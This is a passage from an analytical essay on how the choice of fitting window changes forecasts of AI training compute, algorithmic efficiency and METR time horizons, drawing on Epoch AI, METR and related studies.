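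Epoch AI's explanation is that a few companies began to spend far more in late 2015, while ordinary models stayed on their earlier trend. The expensive models raised compute at the end of the first window, which made growth look faster than it was in either group's longer record. Epoch AI preferred this account partly because a single trend hadn't held after 2017, but it wasn't confident about how it had divided the models. It had first chosen the large models by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced the choice, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Two lower thresholds gave doubling times of 10.7 and 11.6 months, so the slow rate didn't depend much on the exact cut-off.

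The growth rate depended on where the window began. The large-model series starts with the AlphaGo systems, which used far more compute than any model before them, and this high starting point makes the fitted line less steep. Among models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero raises the growth rate from 2.7x to 3.0x a year.

Epoch AI said the slowdown might be noise but also suggested possible causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies hadn't disclosed. The rate of 2.3x a year didn't last, though these were sensible reasons to expect it to.

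### The refit of May 2024

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98. A model is notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or is widely used. Frontier models are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. The last column compounds each central growth rate over five years.

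| Models | Fitting window | Growth rate | 90% interval | Growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x a year | 3.7x to 4.6x | 1,160x |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x a year | 1.5x to 11.8x | 1,650x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x a year | 4.9x to 5.7x | 4,180x |
| Frontier | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x a year | 3.6x to 4.9x | 1,310x |

For comparison, 2.3x a year compounds to 64x over five years and OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling to about 205,000x.

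Epoch AI took the 4.4x rate since February 2022 as a sign that the trend had held. The central estimate agrees with the longer record, but the interval is wide enough to contain both the 2.3x rate and OpenAI's 11.5x. Over five years, the ends of the interval imply 8-fold and 230,000-fold growth in compute. On a log scale, this interval is more than nine times as wide as the one for the full window. Most of the extra width comes from the window being shorter by a factor of 6.4, and much of the rest presumably comes from having fewer models.

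Very small samples can give strikingly high growth rates, even over several years. Epoch AI found that the training compute of OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year between August 2017 and May 2024. When it counted only the five flagship GPT models, the rate was 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and a starting point for forecasts. This range covers most of the central estimates in the table, but it is narrower than the uncertainty in any forecast based on them. Even without future shocks, growth of 5x a year gives about three times as much compute after five years as growth of 4x.

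### How Epoch AI found the 2018 break

The slower frontier rate depends on a break in the trend that Epoch AI found by testing different dates. It fitted a straight line, a line with a kink, two lines separated by a jump, and a curve whose growth accelerates. For the kink and the jump, it tried every date that left at least ten models on each side and kept the one with the lowest (best) score on the Schwarz criterion.

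The kinked line fit better than the straight one, scoring 201.5 against 222.4 (lower is better), and it fit better in all 1,000 resamples of the data. The best-fitting date for the kink was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had found a slowdown after about 2017 in an earlier version of the same database. He kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute, and the kinked line scored 32 points better than the straight one, where a difference of 5 to 10 counts as strong evidence.

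These scores somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. Lohn and Epoch AI used largely the same models, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. Resampling individual models also treats their errors as unrelated, so it doesn't guard against the spurious bends that a random walk can produce.

The slope after the break is less certain than the existence of a slowdown. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual among modern models. Including them, or allowing a jump instead of a kink, changes the recent growth rate:

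| | Kink | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo models | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| With them | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |

Both AlphaGo models date from 2017, just before the 2018 break. A kinked line has to be continuous, so these two very high points pull the line up at the bend, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. A line that can jump at the break can drop to a lower level after them.

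Epoch AI's text gives 3.3x a year as the growth rate from the best fit with the AlphaGo models included. However, its appendix shows that the jump fits those data better than the kink (195.1 against 201.4, where lower is better), with growth of 4.4x a year after the jump. Without the AlphaGo models, the two fits score within 2 points of each other, too close to choose between them. The better-supported fits therefore put recent growth between 4.2x and 4.8x a year. The 3.3x rate is much lower because the kink forces a continuous line through the two unusual AlphaGo models.

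Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 used far less compute than was available. They could increase training compute quickly by adding chips to small clusters until, at around 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If this is right, the earlier growth was a one-off catch-up, and a forecaster should leave it out of the fitting window. But Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and proposed it after seeing the break.

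### Which models count as the frontier

Changing the definition of a large model can affect the forecast as much as changing the window. Epoch AI's 2022 definition, which selects models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time, would have given growth of 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI's newer top-ten rule gives 5.3x a year for the same years and database. Over five years these rates differ by a factor of 6.0, while starting the frontier series in 2018 instead of 2010 changes the five-year forecast by a factor of 3.2.

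The choice of ten has little effect on the result. Epoch AI tried every number from 5 to 20 and got growth rates between 5.2x and 5.4x. A more likely cause of the gap is that developers release many more models now than in 2010. As the field grows, the top ten become a more extreme group, while a threshold measured in standard deviations keeps roughly the same share of models. The top-ten rate is more relevant for forecasting record training runs, but it will overstate growth in typical large models.

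Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, measured another quantity, the total compute of all notable models released in a year, which grew 6.3x a year between 2017 and 2023. They left out 2024 because models enter the database some months after release, and an incomplete final year would have lowered the estimated growth rate.

Kumar and Manning also decided not to extrapolate the 6.3x. A separate estimate, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that AI developers use, gave 3.4x a year for all AI computing. They averaged the two rates, giving the second three times as much weight, and arrived at 4.1x. They say the weights were subjective, but the method uses evidence about supply that no choice of fitting window could provide. Averaging the logarithms, which suits compound growth better, would have given 4.0x.

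### Forecasts from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Grok 4

The best way to test a fitting window is to forecast models released after it. Epoch AI refitted its data using only models released before June 2020. In that fit, training compute had grown 3.2x a year since 2010 for notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x).

The table projects GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP forward from May 2020 at these and other rates. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 (July 2025).

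| Growth rate | Where it comes from | GPT-4 forecast | Error | Grok 4 forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | Large models, 2015–2022 | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | 6 times too low | 0.2 × 10²⁶ | 24 times too low |
| 3.2x a year | Notable models, 2010–June 2020 | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 times too low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 times too low |
| 4x a year | Lower end of the 2024 summary | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times too low | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too low |
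| 5x a year | Upper end of the 2024 summary | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 times too high | 11 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 times too high |
| 6.9x a year | Frontier models, 2010–June 2020 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 times too high | 59 × 10²⁶ | 12 times too high |
| 11.5x a year | OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 28 × 10²⁵ | 14 times too high | 830 × 10²⁶ | 165 times too high |

Compute actually grew about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. This is outside both intervals from June 2020, even though each used a decade of data. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the past average growth rate, not future shocks. Under the random-walk formula, with yearly shocks of *K* = 0.6 and a horizon ratio of 2, a five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 5. By that standard, the slow forecast's error was ordinary and the fast forecast's was fairly large, at about 1.5 times the typical size.

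The two forecasts used the same ten years, so they differ only because they include different models. Averaging the two rates on a log scale would have given 4.7x a year, which predicts GPT-4's compute almost exactly and overestimates Grok 4's by a factor of 1.7. Averaging worked because one forecast happened to be too high and the other too low.

Epoch AI's extrapolation from models released before June 2020 is only partly a hindcast, because the data came from a database that Epoch had tripled in size since 2022. Anyone forecasting in 2020 would have had far fewer compute estimates, and the best-known growth rate at the time was OpenAI's.

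The 4x and 5x rates were fitted to data up to May 2024, so testing them requires a more recent model than GPT-4, such as Grok 4. The largest model known in May 2024 was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Starting from there, growth of 3.7x, 4.2x and 5.3x a year gives 4, 5 and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. All of the refit's long-window rates pass this test, but the nineteen months between the two models are too short to choose between the rates.

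The two short windows give larger errors when each forecast starts from the end of its own data. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, at roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017 gives 2 × 10³¹ by July 2025, about 45,000 times Grok 4's compute. This error is much larger than the factor of 165 in the table because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier and the record then barely rose for two and a half years. The large-model trend stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Growth of 2.3x a year takes it to only 1.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, which is too low by a factor of about 36. The forecast was already too low by a factor of 10 when GPT-4 came out, a little over a year after the forecast's starting point.

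Lyzhov used an even shorter window, 2018 to 2020, in which training compute took more than two years to double. His aim was to show that OpenAI's trend no longer held, not to forecast. But extending that growth rate from GPT-3 would have underestimated Grok 4's training compute by a factor of at least 280.

Forecasters who extrapolated from about two to six years of data got growth rates wrong, some too high and others too low. In each case, the most recent years seemed to justify the rate. OpenAI's window ended with an unusually large model, and the 2.3x window began with several unusually large models. Rates from longer windows had smaller errors, but those errors still exceeded the stated intervals.

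### The newest estimate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The estimate covers the five largest language models at any given time, a narrower group than the frontier models in the 2024 refit. An Epoch AI analysis of 63 frontier models of all kinds released since 2018 found growth of 4.2x a year, and starting the window in 2017 or 2019 made little difference.

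The window may end earlier than the update suggests. *Trends in AI* also reports that compute in this series has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, which suggests that the data stop in the second half of 2025. Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate.

Models released after Grok 4 might have used more compute. Epoch AI counts only models whose compute it can estimate, so the 2026 flagships, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, either used less compute than Grok 4 or have no estimate. Estimates for closed models are often rough. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "Speculative", and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a factor of nine.

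Training runs could plausibly get smaller. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that leading companies have been putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, because they want to be sure of a method before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 had been trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals.

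The missing estimates could change the result of the test above. If no training run had exceeded Grok 4's compute by November 2026, the compute of the largest run would have grown by an average of only 3.2x a year since GPT-3, the same rate as for notable models up to June 2020. If the 5x trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would by then have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecast that looked too low in July 2025 might therefore turn out to be right, but the published data aren't enough to tell.

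### Limits on further growth

Whichever window a forecaster picks, one reason to expect slower growth is the limit on how long training runs can usefully last. Epoch AI finds that the largest language models have trained for 1.4x longer each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start later with better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If all other growth continued, compute would then grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

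Adding chips takes longer at larger scales. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large new data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its result. For OpenAI, this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI expects the effect on training compute to come later, because companies can keep it growing at 5x for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. It also says the added delay might be only half as long.

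Spending is the third limit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, and would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Trends in AI* now puts that growth at 3.5x a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's 3x. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5x a year. If training runs stop getting longer and world capacity grows at that rate, the largest run can grow 5x a year only if its share of the world's AI chips doubles every year.

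These limits lie in the future, so a fit to past compute can't include them, and their timing is uncertain. Their effect is about as large as that of the fitting window. If growth slowed from 5x to 3.6x a year after the first year, compute after five years would be lower by a factor of 3.8, slightly more than the difference between fits to frontier models since 2010 and since 2018.

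## Including the years before the Transformer

In June 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the neural-network architecture that underlies today's large language models. A forecaster might start the fitting window there because earlier systems worked differently. For language-model compute, this window gives a growth rate too fast to last, while for frontier models of all kinds it gives a slower rate than a window starting in 2010. For algorithmic efficiency, the best starting point depends on whether the Transformer was a one-off gain or the start of faster progress.

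### Language models catching up

In its 2024 refit, Epoch AI started its language-model fits in June 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before then. From June 2017 to May 2024, language-model training compute grew 9.5x a year (90% interval: 7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice the rate for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

Epoch AI's explanation is that language models were catching up with the largest AI systems. They were comparatively small in 2017, but developers scaled them up quickly as they became popular until, in 2020, the largest AI system was a language model, GPT-3. Once the largest language models were at the frontier, their compute could no longer grow faster than the frontier's. If language models grow 9.5x a year and the frontier 5x, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.9 a year, and even a hundredfold gap closes in about seven years.

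Growth among the ten largest language models at any given time fits this account. It slowed around mid-2020, although the date could be anywhere from early 2019 to early 2022.

| Language models | Period | Growth rate | Growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x a year | 79,000x |
| Ten largest, straight line | June 2017 to May 2024 | 10.0x a year | 98,000x |
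| Ten largest, after a kink | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x a year | 3,300x |
| Ten largest, after a jump | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 6.7x a year | 13,300x |

The fits with a kink and with a jump score within a point of each other on the Schwarz criterion, and about 15 points better than the straight line. The data therefore don't favour growth of 5.0x a year over 6.7x, though extrapolations at the two rates differ by a factor of four after five years. If the models were evenly spaced in time, the kinked fit would imply growth of about 27x a year before mid-2020.

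Models released after the fit provide a small test of the growth rates. Starting from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, growth of 9.5x a year gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, which is 3.5 times the estimate for Grok 4. Growth of 6.7x gives twice the estimate, and 5.0x gives 1.3 times. This is what the catch-up explanation predicts, though the test covers only nineteen months.

Adding the 21 earlier models wouldn't solve the problem, because the window would still include the years of catching up. A forecaster who wants a growth rate that can last should start the window after the Transformer, in about mid-2020, even though this leaves only four years of data up to the refit.

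### Frontier models since 2010 and earlier

For frontier models of all kinds, including the earlier years raises the fitted growth rate. A fit that starts at about the time of the Transformer gives 4.2x a year, and one that starts in 2010 gives 5.3x, because record training runs grew faster before 2018 than after.

Adding data from the decades before 2010 lowers the fitted growth rate again, because compute grew only about 1.5x a year then. If a forecaster fits evenly spaced data covering 14 years of growth at 1.5x a year and then 14 years at 4.1x, the least-squares rate is 2.5x a year. After five years, a forecast at that rate is 12 times lower than one at 4.1x. Whether a longer window gives a more cautious forecast therefore depends on which years it adds.

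Epoch AI also says growth may have been speeding up smoothly over the decades, in which case no straight line would fit the long record. The accelerating curve it fitted to the data since 2010 scored slightly worse than a straight line for notable models and much worse for frontier models. Those tests can't settle what happened around 2010, because they use no data from earlier years.

### Algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023

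Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. An efficiency growth rate of 2x a year means next year's methods need half as much compute for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this rate from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023, a window with about equal time before and after the Transformer.

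They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls as developers increase the number of parameters, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like having more of both:

$$L=\frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(D e^{c(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here *Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *c* are the yearly log growth in efficiency. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of *e* to the power *a* + *c* each year. Their central estimate is that this compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

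The estimate of the Transformer's contribution assumes that the architecture reduces loss by a fixed proportion, which came out at 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, matching that small reduction would take 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This is about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

A one-off gain in the middle of a window inflates the fitted growth rate, because least squares gives the most weight to growth there. Suppose a new architecture makes training ten times as efficient halfway through an 11-year window. By the formula for a jump in level, this adds 1.5 × ln 10 / 11, or 0.314, to the yearly log slope, which multiplies the fitted rate by 1.37. If everything else improved efficiency by 2x a year, the fit would give 2.7x a year. The same tenfold gain spread evenly over the 11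 years would multiply the rate by only 1.23.

A 7.2-fold gain at the same point would multiply the fitted rate by 1.31. Removing it would lower Ho and colleagues' 2.7x a year to about 2.1x and reduce a five-year forecast by a factor of nearly four. This correction is rough because Ho and colleagues didn't fit a line to a single series, and researchers adopted the Transformer over several years.

Whether to take the gain out depends partly on the forecast horizon. If gains of this kind arrive at random, once every 11 years on average, there is an 83% chance of none in the next two years, and the chance stays above one half for horizons up to 7.6 years. As an approximation, a median forecast should therefore leave such gains out for horizons shorter than 7.6 years and include them for longer ones. However, a single event is very weak evidence of how often such gains arrive.

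Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the growth rate by comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. This is weak evidence that the Transformer sped up progress, because the cut-off falls five months before its release, data from before 2017 are sparse, and one of five dates is likely to stand out by chance. Ho and colleagues didn't consider it strong evidence of a drastic speed-up either, but noted that their test could easily miss a smaller one.

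### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' main model treats the Transformer's advantage as nearly the same for large and small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Loss above an unavoidable minimum scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the advantage grows as training runs get larger.

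Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023. They estimate that efficiency had by then improved 3,360-fold over the LSTM, or 2.1x a year since 2012. Three factors make up the total:

- 352x from switching to the Transformer
- 3.7x from the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022, which trains smaller models on more text
- 2.6x from all the other changes they counted, whose value hardly depends on scale

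The 352x estimate is far above Ho and colleagues' 7.2x for the same switch. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60x estimate to Ho and colleagues, but that doesn't match the 7.2x in the 2024 paper. That paper does quote a 61x figure from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a Transformer with an older translation system in 2020.

The result depends heavily on the measured exponents. Varying the gap between them by 25% either way changes the total from 3,360x to anything between 485x and 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though he thinks the results give real support to the idea that gains depend on scale.

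If an algorithm's efficiency advantage grows with compute, the first year of the window affects what the growth rate means. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that differ only in using more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows 1.63x a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A window that starts before 2017 can therefore show steady algorithmic progress even in years without new algorithms, because developers are training Transformers with more compute.

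At a fixed level of performance, the Transformer is still a one-off gain, though the gain is larger at higher levels. It looks like a faster growth rate only when a forecaster tracks the largest models as their compute increases.

### Estimates from later windows

Estimates based on more recent models are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) scored models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods, and estimated it at about 6x a year. Using each family separately gave 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range of estimates runs from 1x to 50x.

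*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) used only models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line gave algorithmic progress of 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average gave about 60×.

| Source | Models used | Efficiency growth rate |
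|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated over 2012–2023 | 2.1x a year (1.8x to 2.6x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models up to 2025 | 6x a year (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x a year |

The estimates in the table measure different things, so they don't show an acceleration since the Transformer. The first two cover only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The later ones also include some gains from post-training, such as teaching models to reason before answering, and they measure benchmark scores instead of loss. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which looks like a large gain in efficiency if the estimate counts only the small model's compute.

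Growth rates fitted over very short windows are noisy. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, compute efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Over a longer period, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model did much better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test with the same training compute. That comparison gives efficiency growth of between 2x and 5x a year.

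Recent data don't always give faster rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score. In that estimate, better algorithms account for an improvement of about 3x a year in open-weight models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

Each estimate's uncertainty is as large as the differences between the estimates. Using updated data, Ho widened the interval on his 2012–2023 estimate to 1.5x–64x, which contains every central estimate in the table. His best guess for current progress, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

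Forecasters still often rely on the older rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates annual growth in effective compute by multiplying growth in algorithmic efficiency, hardware performance (1.5x) and investment (2.5x). It mentions the 6x estimate for algorithms, which would make the product about 22x, but adopts 10x as a conservative figure. That figure implies 2.7x for algorithms, the same as the 2012–2023 rate. After five years, the higher product would yield nearly 60 times as much effective compute as the lower one.

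### Capability measures with no earlier years

For the main capability measures, forecasters can't include earlier years. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which is a Transformer.

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the earliest model among the example scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is GPT-4, from March 2023. Some of the other models may be older, but the method requires results on at least four benchmarks, and only two of its 38 benchmarks date from before June 2017. A model from before that date could qualify only if someone later tested it on newer benchmarks. Neither series can therefore show whether capability grew more slowly before the Transformer.

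### Does a new architecture count as a structural break?

One argument for starting in June 2017 is that an outside event sets the date, but that event stands out only in hindsight. A forecaster in 2018 could have listed several promising new architectures without knowing which would take over.

A new architecture directly changes how much performance developers get from their compute, but not necessarily how much compute they buy. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Transformer may have encouraged larger training runs by making good use of them, yet growth in the largest runs slowed around the time of its release. A forecaster extrapolating compute should therefore look for breaks in the compute data instead of assuming one at the Transformer's release.

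The evidence that the Transformer changed the level of algorithmic efficiency is much stronger than the evidence that it changed the rate of improvement. Even at the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the gain from the Transformer is 3.3 times. When they fitted only the models that weren't Transformers, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for all models, but the interval was too wide to rule out either a large change or none. They also tried letting the scaling exponents change over time, and this predicted held-out results about as well as their main model but no better.

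Experiments have given conflicting results on whether scaling exponents differ between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and they cite an earlier study on speech with the same result. They also report that several other earlier studies found little difference between architectures.

Image recognition offers a rough comparison because it adopted Transformers later than language did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every nine months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.5x a year, close to the rate for language. An older comparison found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, or only 1.7x a year. The first estimate suggests that fast progress didn't depend on the Transformer, but the interval around its nine-month figure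 runs from 4 to 25 months.

The earlier years remain useful if the Transformer changed the level of efficiency, but may not if it changed the growth rate. If the gain depends on scale, choosing whether to include those years is not enough, because future efficiency depends on future compute. Suppose growth in compute slowed from 4.1x to 2x a year, which is about half as fast on a log scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would then grow by about 1.3x a year instead of 1.63x, a slowdown that no choice of starting date would predict.

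Treating every major advance as a break also leaves too little data and omits the contribution of such advances. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, was equivalent to roughly 10 times the training compute. A forecaster who restarted the window there would have only two years of data. Spread over the 12 years from 2012 to 2024, gains of 7.2 times and 10 times amount to a factor of about 1.4 a year. If similar advances keep arriving at that pace, a ten-year forecast that leaves them out will be too low by a factor of about 35.

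## AI capability under different windows

METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, and its estimated growth rate depends heavily on the year the fit starts. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the doubling time as 196 days for a fit starting in 2019 and 89 days for one starting in 2024, equivalent to growth of 3.6x and 17x a year.

### Doubling times by window and task suite

METR had just replaced its set of tasks, so it gave doubling times for both the old and new sets. The ranges are confidence intervals.

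| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223), or 3.6x a year | 196.5 days, or 3.6x a year |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211), or 4.6x a year | 131 days (107 to 161), or 6.9x a year |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days, or 10x a year | 89 days, or 17x a year |

METR published no interval for the 2024 fits, although they use the fewest models and probably have the widest uncertainty.

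METR's new task set has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower values at the start of the window and higher ones at the end make the fitted line steeper. For models released since 2023, the log growth rate rose by 26%, even though the window covered the same years.

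The rate since 2019 hardly changed, but this doesn't show that it is robust to the choice of tasks. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. The new fit uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and these early points strongly affect the slope. Lowering the GPT-4 versions does little to tilt the line in the long window, because they lie well inside it, but it steepens the line in the window from 2023, where they are the first points.

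The new 131-day estimate lies just inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval covers estimates that an entirely new set of tasks might give. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so the two estimates should have been closer.

### How the original study chose its window

Before publishing, Kwa and colleagues found that their estimated growth rate depended on the fitting window. At first they measured only models from 2023 and 2024, whose time horizon doubled about every six months. Without the two models from 2023, it doubled about every three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, and wrote 66 very short tasks, the shortest taking about a second, to measure models back to GPT-2. The longer window gave their published doubling time of 207 days.

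OpenAI's o3 was further above that trend than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), which suggested faster growth in 2024 and early 2025. But only seven frontier models came out in that period, so Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent rate. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope if the faster growth continued.

They also considered curves that bend on the log scale, but they expected the extra parameters to fit noise, because there were only 12 frontier models and a straight line already explained at least 96% of the variance. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit past data at least as well. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so data from before it levels off can't show when it will.

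Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 222 days after o3, provides a small test of these rates. On the new tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. Doubling that every 207 days gives a forecast of 254 minutes for Opus 4.5, while doubling it every three months gives about 660. The 143-day doubling time estimated for 2024 models on the full set of tasks gives 355. METR measured 320 minutes, which is closest to the 143-day forecast and furthest from the three-month one. However, the interval around the measurement runs from 170 to 729 minutes and contains all three forecasts.

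### Five doublings to a working month

A working month of 167 hours is 31 times the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, or about five doublings. Starting from its release in November 2025, the three rates on the new tasks give these dates:

| Fitting window | Doubling time | One-month time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | September 2027 |
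| 2024 onwards | 89 days | February 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by 17 months. The starting point moves it about half as much. At the 131-day rate, starting from the ends of the interval for Opus 4.5 instead of its central estimate gives dates from April 2027 to January 2028. For a target ten doublings away, the dates from the different windows would be almost three years apart.

### Measurements since January 2026

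Models released since then should make it easier to choose between the rates, but their horizons are close to the limit the tasks can measure. Each forecast in the table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

| Model | 196.5-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours |
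| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 8 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11 hours | 17 hours | 28 hours | 11 to over 270 hours |

The first two results exceed all three forecasts, and the forecast with the fastest rate comes closest. But Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and he concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

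Reasonable changes to the analysis shift Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by more than the gap between the forecasts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is close to the slowest forecast. Most of that drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success would also lower the horizon, to 9 hours, even though it adds successes. The fitted curve no longer has to fit failures on very easy tasks, so it can fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

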